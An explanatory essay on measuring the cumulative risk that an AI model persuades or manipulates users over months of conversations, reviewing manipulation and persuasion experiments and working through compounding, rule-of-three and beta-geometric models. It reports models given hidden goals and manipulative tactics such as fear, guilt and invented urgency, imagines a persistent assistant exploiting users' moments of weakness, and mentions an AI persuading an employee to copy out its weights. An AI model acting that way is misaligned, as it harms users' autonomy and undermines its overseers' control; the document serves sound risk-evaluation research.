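# Measuring the cumulative risk of persuasion by an AI over months of contact

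## What a single-conversation test measures and what it leaves out

Conversational AI systems can change what people believe and do. Researchers usually measure this with a short experiment in which a person answers a question, talks for perhaps 15 minutes with an AI system that argues for one side, and then answers the question again. Outside the laboratory, many people talk to the same assistant for months. The risk that matters to them is the chance that, at some point over those months, the assistant gets them to do something they would not otherwise have done.

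A single-conversation test measures how many people give way in one conversation. Even a low rate is less informative about a year of conversations with the same agent than one might hope, because the test leaves out almost everything needed to turn that rate into a yearly one.

### The terms

Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. This deliberately broad definition includes a doctor explaining a scan and a salesman inventing a deadline. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning, for example through deception or pressure. The distinction follows the framework in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). The paper identifies generative AI's ability to reply and its ability to sustain a long conversation as two new sources of risk.

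The attempt rate is the share of conversations in which an assistant tries to persuade the user. Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, have estimated a similar rate by asking models to argue for harmful or conspiratorial positions and counting how often they complied. According to *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never complied on plainly harmful topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. These figures cover only persuasion on request, so they do not measure how often an assistant tries to persuade someone unasked.

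The risk to measure is that a person gives way, meaning that they do, or firmly accept, what the AI was pushing for. Two more terms describe how instances of giving way accumulate, and they are easiest to explain with a small example.

If 100 people each talk once a week to an assistant that is trying to sell them a worthless subscription, 10 might buy it in week one and 9 of the remaining 90 in week two. The hazard, the chance that someone who has not yet given way will do so in the next period, is then 10% in both weeks. The cumulative risk, the share of people who have given way at least once by a given time, is 19% after two weeks.

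A researcher who stopped after week one would have seen only the first 10 buyers and could not tell from them what would happen in week two. Those 10 may have been the only people in the group whom the assistant could ever persuade, in which case nobody buys in week two and the cumulative risk stays at 10%. Or the assistant may learn something from the 90 refusals and sell to 18 of those people in week two, which brings the total to 28%.

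Some of the 10 might have bought the subscription anyway. The background rate is how often people would change their minds or take the action without the AI's attempts to persuade them. If 4 people in a comparable group of 100 buy the subscription in week one with no assistant pushing it, the assistant accounts for about 6 of the 10 sales. Over a year, many more people change their minds about a policy or move their savings for their own reasons, so a year-long risk figure needs a comparison group followed for a year.

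### Measuring manipulation in one sitting

A single-conversation test measures a person's beliefs or choices before and after one conversation with an AI. These tests have become quite sophisticated. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues ran nine such studies with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The researchers work at Google DeepMind and tested the company's own model, Gemini 3 Pro.

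The studies covered three topics. In the policy studies, participants considered a public question, such as whether local police should use live facial recognition in public places. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two invented supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that works within 20 minutes but leaves some users groggy and a slower one with few side effects.

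Every participant first marked a position on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then talked for at least five exchanges with a model that the researchers had given a hidden goal and told to use specific manipulative tactics (explicit steering). Another third talked with a model that had the hidden goal but was given no such tactics and was told not to deceive or make things up (non-explicit steering). The remaining third didn't talk with an AI and instead read flip cards with six short texts chosen to favour one side. Afterwards, everyone marked the scale again and received offers to act on their final position.

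The flip cards are a demanding control, because reading six one-sided arguments may well change a participant's position. The researchers wanted to know how much a conversation adds to that effect. However, the control group does not provide a background rate of opinion change, because its members also read persuasive text. People nobody was trying to persuade would probably have changed their positions less.

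Akbulut and colleagues counted two kinds of belief change, depending on where a participant started. Participants flipped if they started on the opposite side of 50 from the model's goal and ended on the same side as the goal. Those who already agreed with the goal or started at exactly 50 could not flip, so the researchers recorded whether their belief grew markedly stronger. A little under half of the participants started out opposed, and the figures for flips include only them.

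Participants then made a choice that they believed involved real money. In the policy studies, they could donate part of a £3 or $3 bonus to a campaign group. In finance, British and American participants received an extra £1 or $1, which they could keep or stake on the allocation they had just chosen. In the health studies, participants could trade some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement they preferred. They learned at the end that the groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

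The percentages below come from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published. The rows for belief flips include only people who initially opposed the goal.

| Outcome | Flip cards | AI with a goal only | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief flip, policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Belief flip, finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Belief flip, health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Money committed, policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
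| Money committed, finance | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Money committed, health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these results mainly as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. In finance, 327 people flipped after talking with the explicitly steered model and 175 did not, so the odds were 1.87. Among the readers of flip cards, 153 flipped and 282 did not, so the odds were 0.54. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.44. The table shows that 65% flipped in the first group and 35% in the second, a little less than twice the share, but the odds ratio could be misread as three and a half times. Projecting such a result over many conversations requires the percentages, because the same odds ratio can correspond to a large or a tiny difference in the number of people affected.

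The AI changed people's beliefs far more readily than the amount of money they committed. It produced a statistically significant rise in money committed only in finance, of about 8 to 10 percentage points over the cards. In policy the rise was under 3 points and could have been due to chance. In finance and health, participants put their money behind whichever option they had come to prefer, which for some was the one the AI had argued against. The money committed therefore shows willingness to act after the conversation, which is slightly different from choosing what the AI argued for.

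One explanation for the model's weak results on health is that the flip cards it was compared with in those studies were unusually effective. They took the form of reviews from a focus group and converted 46% of initial opponents with no AI involved. Participants also rated the model as more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects.

### Trying and succeeding are different things

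Akbulut and colleagues distinguished propensity, how often the model uses manipulative tactics, from efficacy, how often people's beliefs or behaviour change. To measure propensity, they used a second language model to check the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, invented urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies from the explicitly steered model and 8.8% of replies from the model given only a goal.

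The instruction to manipulate more than tripled the use of manipulative tactics. In the policy studies it made no significant difference to any of the outcomes, and 49% of opponents flipped in one group and 46% in the other. Users were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it disparaged an out-group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. These are correlations, and the model may well have used guilt mainly with people who were already resisting. The automated judge agreed with expert labels about 95% of the time on clear cases, but it matched human raters only 57% of the time on a set of deliberately hard ones.

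Counting manipulative sentences in a company's chat logs would therefore give a poor estimate of how many users had been persuaded. Neither quantity shows how often an assistant attempts persuasion, because the researchers assigned the model a goal in both groups that talked to it, so it was trying to persuade in every conversation. The percentages in the table apply only to conversations that contain an attempt. Estimating risk over months also requires the attempt rate, since an assistant that tries once in a hundred conversations presents a different yearly risk from one that tries every day.

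### Against the best human persuaders

A second large project, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively. It included four experiments, with 18,978 conversations among 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a 0–100 scale, and software then paired them at random with an AI or a human persuader, without their knowing which. Conversations lasted two to ten turns, and participants could stop after the second. A typical conversation took six turns and 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unpolitical. This is much closer to a true background condition than the flip cards are, because nobody was trying to shift the control participants' views.

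The human persuaders included 87 winners of a persuasion tournament with more than a thousand entrants, 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions) who had picked the issues and prepared for about eight hours each, and 19 professional canvassers who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Relative to the control group, ordinary online workers shifted agreement by 4.7 points, the canvassers by 6.9, the tournament winners by 7.2 and the debaters by 8.3. The AI models shifted it by about 13. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, in which they could study the AI that had beaten them. The debaters then achieved their best result, 9.7 points, but the AI was still about 4 points ahead.

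An average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moved 13 points, or that a quarter of the participants moved 50 and the rest did not move at all. The same paper also calculates how many people changed sides. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with between 24% and 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. This calculation has no comparison with people whom nobody tried to persuade, so the 48% includes any participants who would have changed their minds anyway. Even so, nearly half of the opponents changing sides within a quarter of an hour is a high starting figure, and it suggests that the effects of a single conversation are not always small.

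The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions, using real money and a real charity. After talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked with the AI gave about 21 pence more on average, and those who had talked with a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. Part of the AI's lead over the canvassers came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, a smaller gap than the three-to-one ratio between the average increases suggests. A count of people who gave way would use the number of givers, not the size of their gifts.

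### Opinions that move back and money that does not

Both research teams measured two kinds of outcome, and over a long period the two behave very differently.

People's positions on a scale can shift back after a conversation. Someone who starts at 40, opposed to a policy, may move to 60 after a persuasive conversation and drift back to 45 by the end of the month. They have crossed the line at least once, so they count towards the cumulative risk as defined above, but in a survey at the end of the month they would look like someone the AI had failed to convince. If this happened to a group of people every month for a year, all of them would have crossed the line at least once, yet possibly none would be on the AI's side on the last day of December. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the shift had disappeared when they contacted participants again some months later.

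Some actions cannot be undone, such as transferring money, typing a password into a chat window or casting a vote. The cumulative risk of such actions can only rise or stay level, and later regret or forgetting does not lower it. A single success may also be all that a persuader needs. Anna Gausen of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, made this point in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about the institute's experiments. Gausen described persuading a human as a weak link in other dangers, such as an AI system getting its own weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) copied out of the laboratory. An employee who refuses to help on 99 days and agrees on the hundredth may still let the weights out.

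Per-conversation figures for belief change and for action therefore need different treatment, even when they come from the same experiment. The cumulative effect of repeated shifts in opinion depends on how much of each shift lasts until the next conversation, while the cumulative risk of an irreversible act depends on how the hazard changes among the people who have so far refused. Belief flips are measured more often and give larger numbers, but it would be a mistake to use them in a calculation meant for acts. In the policy studies by Akbulut and colleagues, 46% of opponents flipped after talking to the model given only a goal, while 15% of all participants in that group offered any money, compared with 12% of those who had read the cards.

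Some cases fall in between, such as a person who signs up for a monthly payment and later cancels it, or one who tells friends about a new conviction and then finds it embarrassing to back down. For these cases, a researcher has to decide beforehand what counts as being persuaded, and whether someone who later changes their mind still counts.

### What the second conversation would bring

The most obvious omission is a second conversation. Without one, researchers can't measure the second hazard, which is the chance that someone who refused the first time will be persuaded the next. They also can't tell whether the people who refused could never be persuaded or just hadn't been persuaded yet.

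In the three experiments on opinions by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could return for further sessions, and 4,055 people held 16,088 conversations, about four each. But within a study each session concerned a different issue, and the software drew a new partner at random. The statistical model adjusted for the number of previous conversations. Participants therefore had repeated contact with persuasion, but not with one persuader who wanted one thing from them, which is the situation that matters for long-run risk.

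In both projects, the AI had no earlier contact with participants and at most a few minutes to find out what each one cared about. An assistant that someone has used for months would have a memory of earlier conversations, which may include which arguments failed and which worries come up late at night. Familiarity might also make the assistant less persuasive, since the user has had months to notice its habits and mistakes.

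A persistent agent could also choose when to make its case. Hackenburg and colleagues opened their platform in set four-hour windows, so the persuader had to make its case then. A persistent agent with the same goal can wait three weeks and raise the matter on the day the user mentions a pay rise or a quarrel.

The experiments restrict participants' freedom to leave or to check what they are told. Akbulut and colleagues required at least five exchanges, and participants in the policy studies could not leave the browser window, which kept them from looking up the invented charities. Hackenburg and colleagues let people leave after two turns, but paid them about £12 an hour and excluded those who failed an engagement check. At home, a person who feels pushed can close the application, ask a friend, take time to think or switch to a competitor. Each of these would tend to lower the risk. They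 also change who is left to study, and it is hard to say in advance whether the people still talking to a pushy assistant after six months are the most resistant users or the most trusting.

Some of these omissions could make the single-conversation figure too low and others could make it too high, so it cannot simply be called an underestimate. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether a shopping assistant could steer people towards sponsored e-books. They list the single shopping session as a limitation, and expect that repeated contact could either strengthen the effect as trust builds or make customers more sceptical. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of conversations held over several weeks, is introduced with a similar criticism of the field, that studies tend to treat attitude change as a single end-point when it is a process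 over time. Gausen went further and told the audience that influence accumulates and can increase with repeated exposure, which is plausible but cannot be established by single-conversation experiments.

Hackenburg and colleagues write that, because people may talk with AI many times, future work should test whether repeated conversations "sustain or compound ...". They also mention that their persuaders were strangers to the participants, and that it is hard to get 15 minutes of close attention from unpaid people.

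Akbulut and colleagues do not include repeated contact among the limitations they discuss. They list the artificial setting, the restriction to text, effects on groups and on society, highly personalised techniques, and subjects they did not study, such as companionship and romance. Long acquaintance would matter a great deal in companionship, but they raise companionship as another context to test and do not mention duration. In Google DeepMind's public summary of the work, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) warns that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour in the world. The next steps King announces are to study discussions of deeply held personal beliefs, then audio, video and images, and AI systems that can act on their own, but not longer contact.

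The omission has some practical importance because results like these inform decisions about releasing models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the company's pre-release checks, including whether the model had reached a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, at which it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without countermeasures. The model was more effective at manipulation than the non-AI comparison but not significantly more effective than earlier models, and it stayed below the alert threshold, the point at which the company would look more closely. Google DeepMind calls this part of its framework exploratory. The studies measured one conversation per person, so they would have given the same result for a model that was no better than its predecessor at manipulating someone in a first conversation but much better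 in a twentieth.

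## The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose an assistant has a 1% chance of getting someone to give way in any one conversation. The person then has a 99% chance of refusing. If the next conversation is no different, and the first has no effect on it, the chance of refusing both times is 99% of 99%, or 98.01%. After n conversations it is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times. Anyone who has not refused every time has given way at least once, so for a chance p per conversation:

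cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The calculation starts from the probability of refusing every time because that can happen in only one way, whereas a person can give in at least once in many ways. *Understanding cumulative risk* (McCloy, Byrne and Johnson-Laird, 2009) derives the same formula from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of any particular number of successes in a series of independent trials.

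Someone who talks to an assistant every weekday has about 250 conversations a year, allowing for holidays. If each conversation has a 1% chance of persuading them, the chance that none does so in a year is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the cumulative risk is about 92%. It passes 50% at the 69th conversation, in the fourteenth week. If the chance per conversation is 0.1%, the cumulative risk over the year is about 22%.

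| Chance per conversation | 5 conversations | 50 conversations | 250 (one year) | 2,500 (ten years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 39% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 0.3% | 1.5% | 14% | 53% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 92% |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 22% |

The same totals recur along the diagonals because, when p is small, the cumulative risk depends almost entirely on n times p. While that product is small, the cumulative risk nearly equals it. When the product reaches 1, the cumulative risk is about 63%.

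### Adding up the hazard

The chance need not be the same in every conversation. In general, the share of people who have not yet given way, which statisticians call survival, is the product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where each p is the hazard in that conversation. Logarithms turn this product into a sum. If H is the total of −ln(1 − p) over all the conversations, then:

survival = exp(−H), and cumulative risk = 1 − exp(−H)

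When p is small, −ln(1 − p) is almost equal to p (0.01005 when p is 1%), so H is close to the sum of the hazards. In continuous time, H is the area under the hazard curve. In the example with a 1% chance per conversation, H is 2.51 and exp(−2.51) is about 0.08, as before.

This form makes it easy to combine risks that vary between conversations. Fifty conversations with a 2% risk each, followed by 200 with a 0.1% risk each, give an H of about 1.2 and a cumulative risk of 70%. The order doesn't affect the total at the end of the year, but it greatly affects when people are persuaded.

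The cumulative risk also depends on how often the AI tries to persuade. If it tries in only one conversation in 50, it makes five attempts in the year instead of 250. H falls from 2.51 to 0.05, and the cumulative risk falls from 92% to about 5%. With five attempts, each attempt would need about a 40% chance of success for the cumulative risk to reach 92% again.

### What a clean test can rule out

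An evaluation in which nobody gives way can only put an upper limit on the chance of persuasion. Suppose 1,000 people each have one conversation in which the AI tries to persuade them, and all of them refuse. If each person had a chance p of being persuaded, this would happen with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this result would occur only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives 1,000 × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. Since ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, the limit is about 3/1,000, or 0.3%.

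By the rule of three, if an event has not occurred in n trials, the upper limit on its probability is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for any n above 30. Some surgeons were then reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications, and Eypasch and colleagues pointed out that accidents could still happen.

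A limit of 0.3% per conversation allows a cumulative risk of about 53% over a year of 250 conversations. Lowering the yearly limit to 5% would require a test of about 14,600 conversations without a single success, and lowering it to 1% would require about 75,000. The whole project by Hackenburg and colleagues, which is large for this field, had 18,978 conversations.

The 53% is a risk the test fails to exclude, not a forecast, and the same clean result is compatible with no risk at all. The limit is also a poor guide to how many successes to expect in a future sample. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, criticise treating three as a reasonable upper limit on that number. If the true chance were 0.3% per conversation, another 1,000 conversations would produce more than three successes about 35% of the time.

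The derivation also needs 1,000 separate people. Ten conversations with each of 100 people would be weaker evidence, because someone who has refused once will probably refuse again for the same reasons.

### The five assumptions

The simple formula rests on five assumptions, and an error in any of them moves the answer.

| Assumption | Effect on the true total if it fails |
|---|---|
| Independence: one conversation does not affect another | Lower if refusing makes people more likely to refuse again, higher if it makes them less likely to |
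| A constant chance, whatever else changes during the year | Higher if the chance rises after the test, lower if it falls |
| The same chance for everyone | Lower, for the same average chance in the first conversation |
| An attempt in every conversation | Lower |
| An event that cannot be undone | Fewer people persuaded at the end than the formula gives, since some have switched back |

The assumptions that attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success can fail separately. If a user grows tired of saying no, earlier refusals affect the chance that the next attempt succeeds, so the attempts are not independent. A software update that makes the assistant more persuasive raises the chance for every user, regardless of their earlier conversations.

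If the average chance of persuasion in each of 250 conversations is 0.1%, the cumulative risk must be between 0.1% and 25%, however the conversations affect one another. The upper limit is 250 times 0.1%. The risk would be at the lower limit if the same few people would give way every time and nobody else ever would. The formula's 22% is close to the top of this range, so links between conversations can make the risk much lower but only slightly higher, unless they raise the average chance in later conversations above 0.1%.

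The formula's result is therefore often closer to an upper bound than to a best estimate, but it is no longer an upper bound if the hazard rises over time.

### Opinions that can switch back

The formula gives absurd results with the wrong input. If p is the 48% of opponents whom the AI won over in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the formula gives a total of 96% won over after five conversations. For the human persuaders, who won over 24% to 34%, it gives 75% to 87% after five short conversations, which is more than professional canvassers would expect.

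The 96% counts everyone who agreed with the AI at some moment, but a change of opinion may not last. Among the participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again, typically ten months later, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If, for illustration, 48% of current opponents switched in each conversation and half of all supporters switched back before the next, the share on the AI's side would be about 65% just after the fifth conversation and 32% just before the sixth. More conversations would hardly change either figure.

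The formula does suit acts that cannot be undone, provided that p comes from a test of such acts.

### Subtracting the background rate

Suppose that 10% of a comparison group, whose assistant never tries to persuade anyone, buy a product over a year. In another group, the assistant tries in all 250 conversations, and each attempt adds a 0.1% chance of a purchase. The chance that all 250 attempts fail is 0.999^250, or about 0.78. If the background influence and the attempts are independent, their hazards add, so the chances of not buying multiply. About 70% of this group (0.90 × 0.78) don't buy the product, and 30% do.

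Subtracting the 10% background rate from 30% leaves 20 extra buyers per 100 people. Dividing those 20 by the 90 people who would not otherwise have bought gives 22%, which is the formula's result for the AI alone and measures how persuasive it was among those 90. Compounding a per-conversation rate that still includes the background rate would credit the AI with purchases it did not cause.

The number of extra people who buy something because of an AI can also shrink over time, even if the AI keeps pushing just as hard. In the earlier example of a worthless subscription, 10% of people bought it in the first week with an assistant pushing it and 4% without. If those weekly hazards stayed the same, 65.1% and 33.5% would have bought it after ten weeks, a gap of about 32 points. After a year, the figures would be 99.6% and 88%, a gap of only about 12 points, because most people would have bought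 it without the assistant.

### How people judge a risk that accumulates

Few people do this arithmetic well by intuition. McCloy and colleagues review a 1997 study in which Doyle told participants that a natural hazard damaged 5 in every 1,000 homes a year, then asked how likely their own home was to be hit at least once over periods of up to 50 years. The correct answer for 50 years is 22%, but none of the participants used the correct method for questions of this kind. Most often they multiplied the yearly chance by the number of years. That gives 25% here, which is close to the correct answer, but with larger risks some participants got answers above 100%. About one in six did not realise that the chance rises with time.

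*The Psychology of Contraceptive Surprises* (Shaklee and Fischhoff, 1990) found similar confusion about contraception. Only half of the participants understood that the chance of avoiding pregnancy falls the longer a couple relies on a method. Those who did often underestimated how fast it falls, and missed how a small difference between two methods grows over time. McCloy and colleagues illustrate the same point with two drugs whose side effects affect 1% and 3% of users a year. Over ten years, those risks rise to 10% and 26%.

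The errors go in both directions. In *Understanding Cumulative Risk Perception from Judgments and Choices*, De La Maza, Davis and colleagues (2019) asked people about floods. One group severely underestimated the cumulative risk and another moderately overestimated it. Ela (2017), summarising earlier research on pregnancy, writes that young adults tend to overestimate the risk from a single act of unprotected sex and underestimate the risk from many.

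Describing a risk over a longer period can change what people intend to do about it. In the 1970s, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, estimated that one American car trip in 100,000 ended in a disabling injury. Over 50 years of driving, or 40,000 trips, the chance of at least one such injury is about 33%. They showed 79 people either the single-trip or the lifetime figures. Of those who saw the lifetime figures, 39% expected to wear seat belts more, while only 10% of those who saw the single-trip figures expected their habits to change. The figures may not explain the whole difference, because the lifetime group also read a statement that seat belts were important, and the single-trip group read one that they were unnecessary.

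Better questions also help people calculate cumulative risk. McCloy and colleagues gave 37 people problems such as an infection that strikes 30% of a village every year. Some worked out, for each year, how many of the original 1,000 villagers had escaped so far. Others started each year with only the villagers who had escaped so far and worked out how many of them would escape again. This second group averaged 22 correct answers out of 24, compared with about 15 for the rest. Whether the problem used percentages or numbers of people made no reliable difference.

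A correct formula can still give a misleading answer. In 2014 The New York Times published charts of contraceptive failure over ten years, calculated from one-year rates. For condoms, a typical failure rate of 18% in the first year became 86% over ten years. For the pill, Gizmodo reported, the charts showed 61% with typical use and 3% with perfect use. FlowingData (2014), a site about data visualisation, shared the charts and then added a warning that the long-term figures were probably too pessimistic.

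*The New York Times's Statistical Contraception Failure*, an article in The American Conservative, explained why compounding a first-year contraceptive failure rate overstates the risk over many years. The calculation applies that rate to all the remaining couples, but those who conceive in the first year are probably more fertile or more careless than the others. Couples also settle into routines, have less sex and become less fertile with age. The result depends on the starting rate too. The Guttmacher Institute's *Failure Rates for the Most Common Contraceptive Methods Have Improved* later reported 13% for condoms, which the formula turns into 75% over ten years.

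*Three-Year Contraceptive Failure Rates During the HER Salt Lake Contraceptive Initiative* (Sanders, Carter and colleagues, 2026) reports measured rates over three years for 4,275 people who received free contraception and counselling in Utah. Among the 1,065 who started on the pill, there were 20 pregnancies in the first year, 9 in the second and 3 in the third. Many had stopped taking it by the third year, so a fair comparison has to account for time spent on the pill. The adjusted rates were 3.0, 2.7 and 1.4 pregnancies per 100 person-years.

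If the first-year pregnancy rate had held for three years, the cumulative risk would have been 8.6%. Adding up the three measured hazards gives 6.8%. Sanders and colleagues report 3.0%, which is the 32 pregnancies divided by everyone who started the pill, although only 35% were still taking it after three years. The 3.0% is the share of starters who became pregnant while on the pill, while the 6.8% is an estimate of the risk for someone who keeps taking it. Researchers studying people who can abandon a pushy assistant would have to choose between the same two measures. With only three pregnancies in the third year, the fall in the pregnancy rate may be chance. If it is real, the users may have become better at taking the pill, or those most likely to become pregnant may have left the group.

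## Why differences between people change the total

When an assistant keeps trying to persuade a group of people, the mix of those not yet persuaded can change, as it did with the pill users in Utah. The most easily persuaded people give way early, so later attempts fall on people who were harder to persuade from the start. The size of this effect depends on heterogeneity, meaning lasting differences between people in how easily they are persuaded.

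### Three populations with the same average

If an assistant persuades 1% of people in a single-conversation test, at least three kinds of population could have produced that result. Everyone may have a 1% chance of being persuaded in each conversation. Half may be immune while the other half have a 2% chance. Or most people may have a chance close to zero while a few have a chance far above 1%. The table shows the cumulative risk in each population if the assistant tries to persuade people in every conversation and each person's chance stays the same.

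| Conversations | Everyone at 1% | Half immune, half at 2% | Widely spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| 50 | 39% | 32% | 17% |
| 250 (one year) | 92% | 50% | 28% |
| 2,500 (ten years) | over 99.9% | 50% | 43% |

In the half-immune population, only 0.98²⁵⁰, or 0.6%, of the susceptible people remain unpersuaded after a year. Everyone else still unpersuaded is immune, so the total stays at about 50% however long the assistant continues.

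If people's chances differ but the average stays the same, a smaller share of people is ever affected, because nobody's risk can exceed 100%. Doubling a 1% chance per conversation raises the yearly risk of 92% by less than 8 percentage points, while cutting it to zero removes all 92. The independence formula therefore overstates the share of people affected whenever chances differ, provided each person's chance stays constant and everyone has the same number of conversations.

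### The beta-geometric model

The last column of the table comes from the beta-geometric model. In this model, a person's chance q of giving way is the same in every conversation, but q varies between people according to a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The parameters α and β set the curve's shape. Its height at q is proportional to q^(α−1) × (1−q)^(β−1), and the mean of the distribution is α/(α+β). The table uses α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, which gives a mean of 0.1/10, or 1%.

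With these parameters, about half of the population have a chance below 0.01% of being persuaded in each conversation, and about 6% have a chance above 5%. That 6% make up roughly two-thirds of the people persuaded in the first conversation. About 2% of the population have a chance above 10%, and each of them will more likely than not be persuaded within seven conversations. Hardly anyone here is close to the average of 1%, and a minority could be persuaded within a fortnight.

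Someone with chance q refuses n times in a row with probability (1−q)ⁿ. The share of the population still refusing is the average of this quantity over the beta distribution. Multiplying the curve by (1−q)ⁿ simply replaces β with β+n, so the average is a ratio of two areas:

survival after n conversations = B(α, β+n) / B(α, β)

B(α, β) is the beta function, the area under q^(α−1) × (1−q)^(β−1) between q = 0 and q = 1. Most spreadsheets have no beta function, but the hazard can be calculated with simple arithmetic. The hazard in conversation t is α/(α+β+t−1), which here equals 0.1/(t+9). It starts at 1%, falls to 0.5% by the 11th conversation and 0.1% by the 91st, and is about 0.04% in the 250th. Multiplying the 250 chances of refusing (0.99 × 0.9909 × 0.9917 and so on) gives 0.718, so the cumulative risk is 28%.

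### Why the group's hazard falls

In the half-immune population, the group's hazard falls even though nobody becomes more resistant. Out of 1,000 people, 500 are immune and 500 are susceptible, and each conversation persuades 2% of the susceptible people who have not yet been persuaded. The first conversation persuades 10 of the 1,000 people, so the hazard is 1%. After 50 conversations, about 182 susceptible people remain alongside all 500 immune ones. The next conversation persuades between three and four of these 682 people, so the hazard is about 0.5%.

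Vaupel and Yashin (1985) describe many versions of this effect in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*. A group's hazard is the average of its subgroups' hazards, weighted by the number of people remaining in each, so it drifts towards the hazard of the subgroup with the lowest hazard. In one of their examples, 80% of a group have a constant hazard of 0.06 and the rest have a constant hazard of 0.01. The group's hazard starts at 0.05 and falls towards 0.01. They suggest that reoffending among released prisoners could decline for this reason if some prisoners had reformed, others were incorrigible, and neither kind changed after release.

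This sorting can hide a growing risk. Suppose that the assistant learns from its failures, and its chance of persuading each susceptible person in the half-immune population climbs steadily from 2% to 4% over 50 conversations. By the 51st, only about 110 susceptible people remain unpersuaded, and the group's hazard is 0.7%, lower than at the start. An evaluator who saw only the group's figures might conclude that users were learning to resist, even though the risk to each remaining susceptible user had doubled.

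Random assignment does not remove the problem, as Vaupel and Yashin point out, because a treatment that works changes who is left in each group. If a safeguard halves susceptible people's chance of being persuaded in each conversation from 2% to 1%, the hazard in the first conversation is 0.5% with the safeguard and 1% without it. By the 101st conversation, the protected group has the higher hazard, 0.27% against 0.23%, because more of its susceptible people have not yet been persuaded. Comparing cumulative risks avoids the mistake of concluding that the safeguard has stopped working. After 100 conversations, 32% of the protected group have been persuaded, compared with 43% of the unprotected group.

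### A test on departing customers

Subscription businesses have used the beta-geometric model to forecast how long customers will stay. Leaving is a different event from being persuaded, but it has the same form, since each customer either renews every year or leaves once. Fader and Hardie (2007), in *How to Project Customer Retention*, applied the model to two groups of customers at an unnamed company. They fitted it to seven years of renewals and compared its forecasts with the renewals in the next five years.

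Among the company's regular customers, 63.1% renewed after the first year. After 12 years, 17.3% were still there, whereas compounding the first-year rate would leave 0.4%. An exponential curve fitted to all seven years, which also assumes a constant rate of leaving, underestimated the 12-year figure by 54%. The beta-geometric forecast came within 2%. For high-end customers, the beta-geometric forecast came within 4%, while the exponential curve was 30% too low.

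The model produces these results without assuming that anyone becomes more loyal. In *A Spreadsheet-Literate Non-Statistician's Guide to the Beta-Geometric Model* (2014), Fader and Hardie follow the regular customers year by year. The average chance of leaving is 37% among all of them, 25% among those who have renewed once and about 13% among those who have renewed four times. Sorting alone could produce this improvement, though a company might credit its loyalty scheme.

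Repeated persuasion has a closer parallel in direct marketing. When marketers mail the same list of prospects repeatedly, the response usually falls from the first mailing to the second, and again from the second to the third. They call this "list falloff", and Fader and Hardie note that Buchanan and Morrison modelled it in 1988 on nearly the same assumptions.

A good forecast does not prove that individuals stay the same. Fader, Hardie and colleagues (2018), in *“How to Project Customer Retention” Revisited*, repeated the exercise, fitting the model to only four renewals. It still worked well for the regular customers but failed for the high-end ones. The researchers then let each customer's chance of leaving change over time. Where it changed, it was more likely to rise than to fall, even while the group's rate of leaving was falling. Allowing for differences between customers still improved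 the forecasts more than allowing for changes in each customer over time.

### Why one conversation per person is not enough

A study that gives each person only one conversation cannot distinguish the three populations, however many people it tests. In all three, a randomly chosen person has a 1% chance of giving way in that conversation, so testing 100,000 people would only make the estimate of that 1% more precise.

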